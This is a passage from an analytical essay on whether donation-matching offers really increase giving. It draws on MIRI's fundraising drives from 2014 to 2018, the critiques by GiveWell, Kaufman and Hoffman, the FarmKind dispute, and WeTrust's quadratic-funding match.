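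But the extra $10,000 comes entirely from backers, so the calculation works only if Thiel would otherwise have kept it and nobody else would have claimed it. The second condition looks doubtful, because the bar was full by December 26. Without Yvain's gift it would have been $15,000 short, and others would have had almost three weeks to fill the gap. If ordinary donors had given that $15,000 at 1:1, Thiel would have paid the same $250,000, and MIRI would have received $15,000 from them instead of $5,000 from Yvain. By giving early, Yvain could have left MIRI $10,000 worse off that winter, as well as giving it less in later years. If another new large donor had given $5,000 in his place, MIRI would have received the same amount that winter.

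This assumes that ordinary donors stop giving once the matching total is reached, and some evidently did. One reader, who usually gave only to MIRI, sent $1,000 to CFAR instead because MIRI had already reached its total. Facebook comments by Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also influenced the decision. MIRI itself wrote that anyone unsure which of the two to support should now give to CFAR.

The previous winter, Yudkowsky had given much the same advice about what to do when one charity's matching cap was full. In CFAR's *Our Winter Matching Drive* (2013), several backers offered to match gifts 1:1 up to $150,000. When MIRI's fundraising bar was almost full, a reader reported that CFAR had raised only $8,000, so there was plenty of room for the $1,000 to be matched.

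For MIRI, however, the $1,000 is a cost of the drive. This donor would apparently have given it to MIRI if the match had not already reached its cap, which the 3:1 rate had filled sooner. Each new large donor who gave $5,000 used up as much of the match as fifteen regular supporters giving $1,000 each. If those supporters then gave to CFAR, some of the benefit of Thiel's money went to CFAR.

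## The 2015 drive and the general case against matching

MIRI again offered its supporters a dollar-for-dollar match in the summer of 2014. A year later it dropped the match, telling supporters that most of its large donors were happy to give regardless and mentioning two outside skeptics of matching, GiveWell and Ben Kuhn. The 2015 drive raised more than any earlier one. By then the doubts that LessWrong members had raised in 2011 had become part of a wider argument about whether any charity should advertise a match.

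### A summer with a match and a summer without

The terms in 2014 were familiar. According to MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014), Tallinn, Evans and Schwall would match every donation up to a total of $200,000 until August 15. The appeal invited donors to "double your impact" by giving. Donors reached the cap, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports more than $400,000 in all from over 100 donors. The counter on the appeal page stopped at 116. MIRI also received more than 850,000 units of Stellar, a cryptocurrency that McCaleb launched during the drive, but did not count them toward the match.

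In the same appeal, MIRI thanked its supporters for winning it over $60,000 in matching money and prizes through another fundraiser, Silicon Valley Gives. It said this money came from sources that "wouldn't have otherwise given to MIRI", so it knew that a match is valuable when it brings in money the charity wouldn't otherwise get. It didn't say the same of the money from Tallinn, Evans and Schwall, who had all backed earlier drives.

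On July 1, 2015, MIRI told supporters in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that it would try something new. It said matching drives had worked well, excited donors and created urgency. But GiveWell and Kuhn had questioned how effective such drives were, and most of MIRI's large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds". MIRI also thought that a match drew attention to dealings between small and large donors and away from the projects their money could fund. It did not say that its earlier matches had misled anyone.

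The remark about large donors is the closest MIRI came to answering bentarm, who had doubted in 2011 that regular supporters would withhold their money if nobody matched it. It does not prove that the earlier matches were illusory. It covers only "most" large donors, so some backers might have held back, and even those happy to donate regardless might have given less. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the promise, made only a year earlier, that a gift would double the donor's impact.

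Soares confirmed that there was no match in the summer of 2015, and that the large donors who would normally have supplied the matching money were giving to the drive itself. In place of a single cap, MIRI (2015) published five targets and described what it would do at each:

| Total raised | What MIRI planned |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue all current work with a year's expenses in hand, and hire one to three more researchers |
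| $500,000 | Expand to about ten researchers, and perhaps hire specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world and make more competitive job offers |
| $3 million | Improve basic operations, hold specialized conferences and start building a larger reserve |
| $6 million | Start further research teams with different approaches |

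MIRI kept every gift whether or not the total reached the next target, so donors were getting information about its plans but no promise of a multiplier. They got less information about the highest targets. In the comments on *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), which Soares posted on LessWrong as So8res, a member called Wei Dai asked what the second approach would be. Soares answered that MIRI had several candidates but had not settled on one, and that he would like to know which Wei Dai preferred.

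At least one reader responded to a particular target, giving $540 "so we can hit the type-theory goal". Others announced gifts from $10 to $25,000 without mentioning the targets. Donors passed the first target with four weeks left and the second before the final week. The drive ended at $631,957 from 263 donors, 42% of the way to $1.5 million.

One donor, DeevGrape, brought matching back. Having already given about $15,000, DeevGrape offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, and thought it unlikely that MIRI would otherwise get the money soon. DeevGrape hoped this was "counterfactual enough for the donation-matching skeptics out there". A MIRI staff member counted down the remaining places until donors had taken all five. Someone who had planned to give $1,000 could trigger another $1,001 from DeevGrape by adding one dollar, unless someone else would have taken the place anyway.

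### What the record total can show

Both summers' totals include the large donors' money, so they are comparable. The 2015 drive raised almost 60% more, from more than twice as many people. If the usual backers gave $200,000 again, everyone else gave about $432,000, more than double what they had given the year before. But MIRI did not publish what the usual backers gave, and a few very large checks could account for much of the rise.

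In those twelve months, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had also brought the risks of advanced AI to a general audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, had gathered leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico, and many researchers then endorsed an open letter on making AI safe. Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grants program, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, added $1.2 million. Soares also listed public warnings from Bill Gates, Steve Wozniak and Sam Altman about an issue that had been "nearly invisible" in most conversations a year or two earlier.

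The 2015 drive also lasted six weeks, compared with less than four for the 2014 drive, and had no cap at which donors might feel that the goal had been met. MIRI had also just won a three-year, $250,000 grant for its own research, which could have encouraged donors by showing that outsiders took the work seriously or discouraged them by making their gifts seem less necessary.

The comparison does show that MIRI could have its best drive so far without a match, at a time when its cause was suddenly prominent. It would have taken an experiment like Karlan and List's to find out whether a match would have raised still more that summer.

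### GiveWell's refusal

Both skeptics whom MIRI named had made their case in public. GiveWell did so first, in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* (December 2011). GiveWell knew donors who were planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities and would almost certainly have let it call those gifts a match. It expected this to bring in more money but refused, because the large gifts were coming anyway and telling others they could double their donations would have felt dishonest. It also looked for a donor who would give only if others did, but everyone it could think of was open to giving unconditionally.

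GiveWell acknowledged that two kinds of matching could be real. In what it calls coordination matching, a project needs a fixed sum and a funder will contribute only if the project goes ahead. For example, a funder might promise $100,000 if the charity can raise the other $900,000. Advertising this as $1 for every $9 donated would be unappealing and also inaccurate, because the funder owes nothing if the other donors give only $899,000. The gift that completes the $900,000 releases the whole $100,000, and no earlier gift releases anything by itself.

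In influence matching, the backer wants to support a charity and draw other people to it, and really will withhold the money if those people don't give. GiveWell accepted that such a match turns $1 into $2, but still advised donors to ignore it. The offer may pull donors away from a charity they think is better. Responding also rewards the backer for putting a condition on money they might have given without one, which encourages more conditions in future.

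A donor who follows this advice can do less good in the short run, which GiveWell did not deny. Suppose she thinks charity B does 60% as much good per dollar as charity A, and B has a genuine 1:1 match. Her dollar does 1.2 units of good at B, counting the backer's dollar, and 1 unit at A. If she ignores the match, she gives up 0.2 units now in the hope that backers will behave better later.

In the comments, Guy Srinivasan, one of MIRI's backers, said he was the person who had promised to spend any unclaimed money on a party. He asked whether GiveWell could run a true match with donors who publicly made the same promise. He was uneasy about his own idea, which reminded him of threatening to harm a kitten unless people donate. Karnofsky, who had written the post, agreed that it sounded like extortion. He preferred to commit to ignoring such offers, because if enough donors did so, backers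 would have nothing to gain from the threat and would give unconditionally.

That prediction is right about a backer who wants the charity to have the money in any case. But a backer who would really rather hold the party than make an unmatched gift will do so, and the charity loses both donations. A donor usually cannot tell which kind of backer she is dealing with. One small donor can also do little to change what backers expect, although her decision determines whether her own gift is matched.

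Vipul Naik, another commenter, objected that the backer pays for the influence, giving a dollar for every dollar moved, and compared the match to a supplier offering a charity half price. Karnofsky accepted the comparison but thought the damage to incentives might outweigh the gain. He also guessed, without a count of either, that illusory matches were the norm and coordination matches the rarest kind.

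### A foundation that fills the gap

Jeff Kaufman blogs about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and time. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (2015), he described a match that is worse for donors than an illusory one. A foundation finds a charity that needs $5 million and offers to match donations 1:1 up to $2.5 million. It keeps its word, but it has also decided to cover any shortfall left when the match ends.

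| Others give | Match | Top-up | Foundation pays in all | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $4 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |

Let *G* be the amount other donors give, in millions of dollars. While *G* is below 2.5, the foundation pays a match of *G* and a top-up of 5 − 2*G*, which comes to 5 − *G*. Each dollar from other donors saves the foundation a dollar, and the charity still receives $5 million in total. In an ordinary illusory match, a gift still adds its own value to the charity's total. Here the donors are in effect giving to the foundation, and what they achieve depends on how it spends the savings.

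Kaufman distinguished the honesty of such an arrangement from its effect. A foundation that planned the top-up from the start has misled people, while one that decides to be generous only after the charity falls short has not. The gifts displace the same amount of money in both cases.

The same thing can happen without a match. If a wealthy supporter had privately decided in 2015 to make sure MIRI reached $500,000, smaller gifts would only have reduced the amount that supporter gave, until the total passed the target. There is no sign that anyone did this. But although MIRI removed a questionable promise by dropping the match, it did not rule out this possibility.

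Kaufman ranked matches on a scale. In the lowest kind, the backer cancels out the donor's gift, as the foundation does. In the next, the backer gives the same amount whatever happens. In the third, the backer responds to the gift but would otherwise have spent the money on something about as good. In the highest, the backer would otherwise have spent it on something the donor values much less.

His example of a match in the middle was Good Ventures' 2013 match for GiveDirectly. Kuhn had judged it genuine because GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give more in total if donors claimed the whole match. Kaufman replied that a foundation trying to do as much good as possible would keep an unclaimed $10 for a later opportunity that it considered about equally valuable. GiveWell disclosed at the time that Karnofsky and a colleague had advised Good Ventures against the match, while another colleague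 had recommended it. GiveWell also acknowledged that the match was in tension with what it had written in 2011.

Kaufman concluded that donors should generally respect a match only when the backer will match gifts to any charity, as some employers do. If the employer has not fixed the total in advance, the donor brings in extra money and also decides where it goes. The rule suits foundations, whose money will go to some charity eventually, but it seems too strict for private backers. If a software entrepreneur would otherwise have spent $50,000 on a boat, a match that applies only to MIRI is as good for MIRI's donors as any employer's.

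The critics' case is stronger if donors take these offers at face value, and Kuhn's survey of about 60 people suggests that they do. *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching* reports that when asked about several matching campaigns, a strong majority believed that all the matches were fully counterfactual. Kuhn warned that this was a small convenience sample. Some respondents presumably read his blog, though, and people who follow arguments about charity seem more likely than the general public to be suspicious. Kuhn advised backers to tell donors where any unmatched money would go.

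### The same dollars counted twice

Ben Hoffman, who had worked at GiveWell, objected even to a match in which everyone keeps their word. In a simple example, two strangers, Alice and Bob, have a dollar each. Alice promises to match the next dollar anyone gives to a charity, and Bob gives it. The charity tells Bob that he caused it to receive $2, because Alice would have given nothing without him. It can tell Alice the same thing, because Bob gave only in response to her offer. Together they are credited with $4, although the charity received only $2.

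Each claim is true on its own if neither donor would have given without the other. People go wrong when they add the claims together, or when each donor treats the other's dollar as free. One way to divide the credit so that it sums to the total is to average what each donor adds over the two orders in which they could have joined. Whoever joins first adds nothing, because neither would give alone, and whoever joins second adds $2. Each donor's average is $1, which is what each paid. Economists call this share the Shapley value.

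Hoffman thought the double credit could lead people to choose worse charities. In his example, Carl and Denise each have a dollar to give. Charity A does 3 units of good per dollar and charity B does 2. If nobody offers a match, they both give to A, for a total of 6 units. Then B suggests that Carl offer to match the next donor. Carl reasons that his dollar will bring in another, so he can do 4 units of good at B instead of 3 at A. Denise sees his offer and reasons the same way. They both give to B, and the total falls to 4.

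Carl's mistake is to ignore what Denise would otherwise have done with her money. Moving both dollars from A to B loses 6 units and gains 4. A match between people who would otherwise have bought ice cream causes no such loss, and it can leave them both better satisfied, as in the bargain that a LessWrong reader described during the Tallinn-Evans drive. The objection therefore depends on where the money would have gone. Hoffman suspected that donations compete with other donations more often than with spending, but he gave no figures.

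During MIRI's drives, one reader put off buying a laptop in order to give, and another was choosing between MIRI and CFAR.

Hoffman's broader complaint was that a two-for-one offer works equally well for a good charity and a useless one, so donors can't use it to tell them apart. He preferred appeals that donors can evaluate, and praised MIRI's winter 2015 drive, which again explained what MIRI would do at several levels of funding. He said he had been more eager to publicize that drive than the ones shortly before or after it. He admitted that a charity's forecasts of its own plans can be wrong, but thought an honest mistake was better than a misleading multiplier, especially if the charity later compares the results with its predictions.

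### GiveWell changes its mind

The strongest practical reply is that matches bring in people who have never given before, an argument GiveWell adopted in 2020. In late 2019, four donors had put up $250,000 to match gifts from people who heard GiveWell's advertisements on podcasts. The full amount was used to match gifts from 740 new donors, about $340 each. GiveWell said it would run more such campaigns, with extra steps to ensure that the matches were true.

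It would ask people who wanted to help it reach a wider audience for an additional gift, and compare the offer with their past giving. It would tell them that it wanted only money they would not otherwise have donated. It would accept no more than other people's gifts had matched, either by asking the backer to wait until the campaign ended or by returning the unmatched money. MIRI had never described anything like the last step to its donors.

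The 740 donors are only limited evidence that matching attracts new donors, because GiveWell did not report how many people would have responded to the same advertisements without a match. GiveWell planned to test whether matching increased the number of new donors. It also expected checking to become harder, since supporters who get used to the campaigns may hold back their ordinary gifts to offer them as matching money.

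Kaufman was disappointed, and in *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021) he objected to GiveWell's claim to offer a "true" match. He thought GiveWell was largely taking backers at their word, although it examined charities far more strictly. He suggested that it turn down a fraction of the offers and find out what the backers did with the money. This would test the claim, but it would be expensive because GiveWell would have to refuse donations.

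A reader of GiveWell's announcement proposed another safeguard. The backer would deposit the money with a third party, which would give the matched portion to GiveWell's charities and the rest to an agreed, less effective charity. Donors could then trust the offer completely. But if they filled only 90% of a $250,000 match, $25,000 would go to a charity that nobody involved thought was the best use of it. Kaufman opposed arrangements like this too, because they reward backers for threatening to spend money badly. A match becomes more believable as the alternative gets worse, so an organization that wants every dollar well spent has reason to choose a better alternative, even though this makes its match less credible.

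### The dispute over FarmKind

The argument resumed in August 2024 over FarmKind, a new donation platform for people who want to help farmed animals. A visitor splits a gift between a favorite charity of any kind and one of the animal charities that FarmKind recommends. FarmKind then adds a bonus to both halves from a fund that other donors have already paid into. Any money left in the fund will go to the animal charities.

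Kaufman simplified the offer in *FarmKind's Illusory Offer* (2024). An organizer has a $30 pot, which will go to the organizer's favorite charity if nobody else does anything. If a donor gives $75 to her own favorite and $75 to the organizer's, the organizer will split the pot equally between the two charities.

| | Donor's favorite receives | Organizer's favorite receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
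| Donor does nothing | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Donor accepts | $90 | $90 | $180 |
| Difference | $90 | $60 | $150 |

The donor has paid $150, and the charities have gained $150. She could have produced the same result by giving $90 to her favorite and $60 to the organizer's. She has more than replaced the $15 that moves from the pot to her favorite, so that money only looks like a contribution from the organizer.

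One of FarmKind's two staff members replied that FarmKind did not call the bonus a match, and that donors had to tick a box saying they understood that other people had already paid for it. The staff member agreed that a gift does not directly increase the total that goes to charity, but argued that it lets the donor choose which charities get the bonus, and that when donors draw the fund down, its supporters have a reason to refill it. The staff member compared this to buying a chicken at a grocery store, which does not help that chicken but makes the store likely to order more next time. The staff member also conceded that people who skim the page might misunderstand.

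The reply also dealt with double credit, which is common well outside fundraising, as when two advocacy groups are both necessary to change a law and each claims the whole result. FarmKind thought that explaining Shapley values would make its appeal much harder to follow, so it chose to talk about increased impact in general terms and stop quoting specific numbers. That is a real concession, because the specific number makes "double your donation" persuasive.

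The tick box addresses part of the complaint about honesty, but the offer still works against what donors say they want, which is a harder problem. Someone whose favorite charity is a cat shelter would do more for it by sending it the whole $150. One critic asked whether readers would be pleased if a platform called OperaKind made the same offer to supporters of their own preferred charity. Defenders answered that many users already care about farmed animals, and that a donor who understands the terms and enjoys the process is not a victim.

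Other commenters thought critics underestimated how often a backer's pledge is conditional. Someone who had worked at three or four nonprofits with matching campaigns recalled only one in which the charity expected the full amount regardless. Charities also propose matches to wealthy donors to get larger gifts from them. Similarly, a backer commenting on GiveWell's 2011 post had said that each of his or her successful matches led to a bigger gift than planned. These accounts are recollections, GiveWell's guess that most matches are illusory also rested on recollection, and nobody in the discussion had a systematic count. If the commenters' accounts are accurate, many matches are partly real, as in shokwave's 2011 model.

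The discussion also included a good example of a match with a purpose other than persuasion. Open Philanthropy had been a major supporter of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. It wanted the fund to become more independent, so it offered to match other people's gifts at 2:1. A commenter who worked on the fund explained that Open Philanthropy was willing to keep paying its share if enough other donors thought the fund worth supporting. Under the match, the fund had to look for those donors, and they could not leave Open Philanthropy to provide all the money. Kaufman would still have preferred a fixed final grant, but this case troubled him less because the donors were used to asking what their gifts would change.

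One commenter called the complaint an "isolated demand for rigour", meaning a strict standard applied to one practice but not to comparable ones. Many organizations in the movement publish no budget and commission no outside review, which arguably makes them harder for donors to judge than matching does. Kaufman agreed that matching was not the most important issue. He had singled it out because the movement had once rejected it and was now gradually returning to it.

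The commenter is probably right about the relative importance. But a promise to double donors' money gives them a specific figure that may be false, whereas a missing budget only leaves them uninformed. A charity can easily correct the false figure by explaining what the backers will do with unclaimed money. This may reduce donations, but only from people who would have given less if they had known.

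The dispute did not produce a common rule. Kaufman wanted organizations in the movement to stop offering matches, but thought the most he was likely to get was a norm that donors should understand what their gifts change. One commenter suggested that FarmKind feature its existing calculator more prominently, which works out how much a meat-eater could donate to offset the effects of their diet. By February 2025 the calculator had its own discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

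### A test for donors

A donor who sees a matching offer can ask what will happen to the money if nobody claims it, who else would receive it, and whether other people will fill the cap anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the backer will really withhold unclaimed money from the charity. Let *v* be the value, to her, of a dollar wherever it would go instead, compared with a dollar at the charity. As before, *p* is the chance that others will fill the cap without her. In a 1:1 match, if the other donors give the same amount whatever she does, each dollar she gives is worth

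1 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × (1 − *v*)

The advertised $2 requires *p* and *v* to be 0 and *q* to be 1. Here are three cases, with rough guesses where no one has published an answer:

| Match | *p* | *q* | *v* | Value of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2014 | 8/9 | 1/3 | 0 | $1.04 |
| A foundation with other good uses for the money, and a cap that will not fill | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | $1.10 |
| An employer that matches gifts to any charity, with no overall limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | $2.00 |

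The 8/9 comes from applying Laplace's rule to the seven MIRI matches between early 2010 and the winter of 2013, all of which donors filled. The 1/3 is a guess based on MIRI's remark that most of its large donors would give regardless. Even if all three backers had been certain to keep any unmatched money, a dollar would have been worth only about $1.11, because the match was so likely to fill anyway.

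A donor can estimate *p* for herself, but she has to ask the charity or the backer for *q* and *v*. If neither will say where unclaimed money goes, she can set *q* at 0 and decide whether the charity deserves her dollar without a match.

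## Matches paid by outsiders in 2017 and 2018

The matching money in MIRI's 2017 and 2018 drives came mainly from poker players, a cryptocurrency start-up, Facebook and PayPal, none of whom were regular MIRI supporters. They matched donations to several charities at once, so MIRI's share depended on how much its donors claimed. Most of MIRI's earlier matches had come from regular supporters, including Thiel, who in winter 2014 offered $100,000 that only MIRI's donors could claim.

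This partly answers the doubt bentarm raised in 2011, when MIRI's backers would probably have given to it anyway. A backer with ten charities on his list can send the money elsewhere, so MIRI may lose whatever matching money its donors leave unclaimed. But if another charity gets that money, the match has only moved it between causes.

Even when the matching money is certain to run out, one more gift to MIRI can increase its share if eighteen charities draw on the same pool, leaving less for the other seventeen. If only MIRI's donors could claim the match, the extra gift would draw no more money from the backers.

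### The poker players' challenge of 2017

MIRI began its December 2017 drive with more money than usual. It had already raised about $3.16 million that year, against a budget of roughly $1.9 million, and hoped to hire around ten research staff over the next two years (MIRI 2017). It set targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million for the drive. It also told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than most to consider other projects, although it knew of none where an extra dollar would do more good.

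The match came from Dan Smith, a professional poker player, and the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley. They ran it with Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a group that collects money from poker players for charities it considers effective. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017), they would match gifts to ten charities dollar for dollar until noon on December 31, up to $1 million in all. MIRI was the only one of the ten concerned with global catastrophes. The other nine worked on global health and poverty, animal welfare, or bail for poor defendants in the United States.

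When MIRI announced the challenge in mid-December, it had received $697,638 from 137 donors, 76% of it in cryptocurrency (MIRI, 2017). More than half of the money came from a single bitcoin gift by Christian Calderon. Without that gift, the cryptocurrency share was 48%.

MIRI also thanked Jacob Falkovich, who had offered a small match to readers of his blog, Putanumonit. His post, *Worried About AI* (2017), pointed newcomers to introductions to the subject and then discussed how opinions about it are distributed, starting with a comparison to climate change. MIRI thought the post had "plausibly" raised over $27,000 that week, including his match. If he matched every donation dollar for dollar, about half of that was his own money. Falkovich was more like the backers of the early drives, in that he was a sympathetic writer raising money from his existing readers. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter*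 (2018) lists his blog among several that had recently recommended giving to MIRI.

Donors reached MIRI's $300,000 share of the poker players' match within two weeks. The drive ended at $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. (The newsletter gives 341 donors, probably because MIRI was still processing gifts sent in December.) From the amounts that MIRI published, the money breaks down like this:

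| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 |
| Poker players' match | $300,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 |
| 42 donors of $5,000 to $50,000 | $631,595 |
| 75 donors of $500 to $5,000 | $113,556 |
| Everything else | about $168,700 |

The last row must include something besides small gifts, because the remaining 235 or so donors could not have given that much if each gave under $500. MIRI did not claim to have listed every large donation.

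The match supplied only 12% of the total, compared with half in a drive like the Tallinn-Evans challenge. It was also almost certain to reach its $300,000 cap. MIRI's donors had given more than twice that amount before the challenge began. After it began, they gave about $1.5 million more, excluding the match, and about $740,000 of that was not from Buterin, whose gift arrived near the end. If a donor gave $1,000 in mid-December and had it matched, she was therefore using room under the cap that someone else would have used, so in hindsight her gift left MIRI $1,000 better off, not $2,000.

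She might have done better to give to one of the other nine charities if she cared about it nearly as much and its donors were leaving matching money unclaimed. Yudkowsky had suggested much the same in 2012 to people choosing between MIRI and CFAR.

### What the poker players would have done otherwise

The backers' record makes it hard to say how much of their money depended on other donors. In the previous year's drive, Martin Crowley put up $525,000 to match what people gave. Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive* reports that his brother Tom added $500,000 once the total had passed $1 million. Smith described this second gift as a surprise. Donors had not been promised it, so they could not have given in order to release it.

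Tom Crowley may have planned to give a large sum to these charities whatever happened, in which case his family would probably have given the matching money anyway. Or the drive's success may have persuaded him to give, in which case the donors had more influence than the terms of the match gave them. The same uncertainty applies to the 2017 challenge, because the backers' limit doubled from $1 million to $2 million while it was running.

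If the $300,000 had not gone to MIRI, the Crowleys would probably have given it to the other charities on the list or kept it for a future drive. A later profile in Card Player describes them as professional daily fantasy sports players, and in it Smith said he believed they saw winning money and donating it as the way they could do the most good. That makes it unlikely that they would have spent unclaimed matching money on themselves. The match could still have brought MIRI money it would not otherwise have received, but it mattered little to a donor who thought malaria prevention as valuable as AI research, whichever charity claimed it.

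### Donors with cryptocurrency

Two thirds of the money in the 2017 drive, about $1.65 million, came in cryptocurrency. Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the three backers of the match gave roughly 90% of that. Buterin had co-founded Ethereum, a network whose currency is ether (ETH), and van Voorden was an early investor in bitcoin. Earlier in the year another donor had given MIRI ether worth $1.01 million.

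A drive that relies on such gifts depends on the currency's price as well as the donors' goodwill. Prices were much lower by the end of 2018, and the cryptocurrency share of that year's drive fell to about 6%, or $57,000. MIRI had partly allowed for this when it set its targets in 2017, leaving out large one-time donations because it thought it unwise to "bank on unpredictable windfalls".

These large gifts can all be explained without a match. Calderon's had arrived by the time MIRI announced the challenge, and Buterin's was more than twice the cap.

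### Four sources of matching money in 2018

The 2018 drive raised $951,817 from 348 donors in five weeks, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* puts the matching money at about 37% of the total. It came from four places:

| Source | Who could benefit | Paid to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Double Up Drive | Twelve charities by the end | $229,000 |
| Employers | Charities their staff chose | over $62,000 |
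| Facebook and PayPal | Charities raising money on Facebook | $40,072 |
| WeTrust Spring | Eighteen charities | about $15,000, or possibly $31,000 |

The WeTrust figure is uncertain because MIRI reported receiving ether worth more than $31,000 from the campaign "all told", which may or may not include its donors' own gifts. Those gifts came to 147.751 ETH, worth about $15,700 at the exchange rate MIRI used in its appeal. If the $31,000 includes them, WeTrust paid a little over $15,000; if not, it paid more than $31,000. The table's totals give a matching share of 36% with the lower figure and 38% with the higher one, so MIRI's 37% can't be used to tell which is right.

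### WeTrust's formula

WeTrust, a San Francisco company that built financial products on Ethereum, ran a donation site called WeTrust Spring. At the end of October, The Daily Hodl (2018) reported that WeTrust would match all donations of ether to the listed charities up to $100,000. By the day before the deadline, MIRI (2018) was instead describing a pool of 500 ETH, worth about $53,000, to be divided by a new formula that gave great weight to the number of donors. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a digital office of Taiwan's government, equated the $100,000 with 500 ETH. WeTrust had evidently fixed the pool in ether, which then lost almost half its value.

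The formula came from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, so MIRI's largest donor of the previous December had helped to invent it. If a charity receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the formula sets its total funding, gifts included, at

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The matching money is the difference between *F* and what the donors gave:

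| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $1,000 | 31.6 | $1,000 | $0 |
| One of $1,000 and one of $10 | 34.8 | $1,210 | $200 |
| 100 of $10 | 316.2 | $100,000 | $99,000 |

The charities in the first and last rows have each raised $1,000, but the one with a single donor gets no match and the one with a hundred donors gets $99,000. In the middle row, the second donor adds $10 to a large gift, which brings in $200.

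The reason for squaring the sum has to do with public goods, meaning things that benefit many people whether or not they pay. Someone deciding whether to contribute considers her own benefit and ignores everybody else's, so people left to themselves give too little. Under the formula, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises total funding by

(√*c*₁ + … + √*c*ₙ) / √*c*ᵢ

With 100 equal donors this comes to $100, and with one donor it comes to $1. A donor will keep giving until her last dollar brings her exactly a dollar's worth of benefit. At that point, the value she puts on one more dollar of funding equals √*c*ᵢ divided by the sum of the square roots. These values add up to 1 across all the donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth a dollar to the whole group, which is the condition for the right amount of a public good. An ordinary 1:1 or 3:1 match doesn't achieve this, because it multiplies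 every gift by the same number however many people share the benefit.

The proof assumes a sponsor who can pay any amount the formula produces, and 500 ETH would not have covered much. For sponsors with a fixed budget, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction of the calculated match. If the first and last charities in the table were the only ones competing for $53,000, the sponsor would pay about 54% of the calculated amounts, and the charity with a hundred donors would get the entire pool. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a variant in which charities receive money from the pool but not the individual gifts. If the sponsor divides the pool in proportion to *F*, the charity with a hundred donors gets about $52,500 and the other gets $500.

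### Why MIRI won

A rule like this favors a charity that can quickly reach its supporters and explain why $10 matters. MIRI ran a week-long campaign telling supporters that gifts of 0.1 ETH (about $11), the minimum that qualified, would raise the match rate on everybody's larger gifts. Some supporters went "deep" into working out which version of the formula WeTrust was using and how a minimum gift could earn a 450% match, which would bring MIRI almost $50 on top of the $11. A charity with as many supporters but no list of their addresses, or no audience that enjoys this sort of puzzle, would have had trouble doing the same in a week.

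MIRI finished first, with 64 qualifying donations. The Lupus Foundation was second, with 22 donations totaling 23.851 ETH. MIRI received over 91% of the matching money that WeTrust allotted. Its donors had given at most 86% of the ether, assuming the other sixteen charities raised nothing, so MIRI received more than it would have under a proportional match. But most of its advantage came from raising six times as much as the runner-up.

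Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can tell donors apart and that donors decide independently, and they acknowledge that collusion is a weakness. If the sponsor could not tell donors apart, one person with $1,000 could pose as a hundred people with $10 each and collect the $99,000. There is no sign that MIRI's supporters invented any donors, and asking people for small gifts was within the rules. However, the formula treats each gift as a measure of how much the donor values the charity. If a supporter sends $11 because MIRI has explained how the gift will affect the match rate, the amount partly reflects how well MIRI communicates.

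WeTrust's money may have been the most conditional of the four. Its chief executive, George Li, told Crowdfund Insider that the match was an incentive to connect cryptocurrency holders with nonprofits (*Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday*). WeTrust was promoting its own platform, so it might not have given the money to charity otherwise.

WeTrust also seems to have kept some of its 500 ETH pool. If it had handed out the full amount, MIRI's 91% share would have been worth about $48,000, but MIRI reported only $31,000. Unless ether lost more than a third of its value before MIRI calculated that figure, WeTrust kept part of the pool. Another gift to MIRI might then have drawn on money that no charity would otherwise have received. The amount would have depended on the exact matching rule, which MIRI's own supporters were struggling to reconstruct.

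### Sixteen seconds on Facebook

On November 27, 2018, the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, Facebook and PayPal offered to match $7 million of donations dollar for dollar, beginning at 8 a.m. Eastern time. They would match up to $2,500 per gift, $20,000 per donor and $250,000 per charity. The year before, donors across Facebook had used up a $2 million pool in 86 seconds. Colm Ó Riain, who ran MIRI's fundraising, wrote a page explaining how to give fast enough to be matched. Volunteers from the effective altruism movement set up a second page for gifts to MIRI.

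The $7 million ran out during the sixteenth second. By then eleven of MIRI's donors, some of whom had set alarm clocks for the event, had made twenty gifts totaling $40,072. The companies matched these gifts, which made up 66% of the $61,023 that MIRI's supporters gave through Facebook that day. MIRI received the rest without a match.

An extra gift clearly did not increase what Facebook and PayPal paid. They were going to spend $7 million within seconds, so each matching dollar that went to MIRI was a dollar less for a charity whose donor clicked a moment later. But MIRI was far below its own $250,000 limit, so a quick donor did not take the match from another MIRI supporter, as she would have in the poker players' challenge, and MIRI gained twice her gift.

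What this was worth to her depends on the charity that lost out. Let *v* be the value she puts on a dollar there, compared with a dollar at MIRI. With a 66% chance of being in time, each dollar she gave was worth

1 + 0.66 × (1 − *v*)

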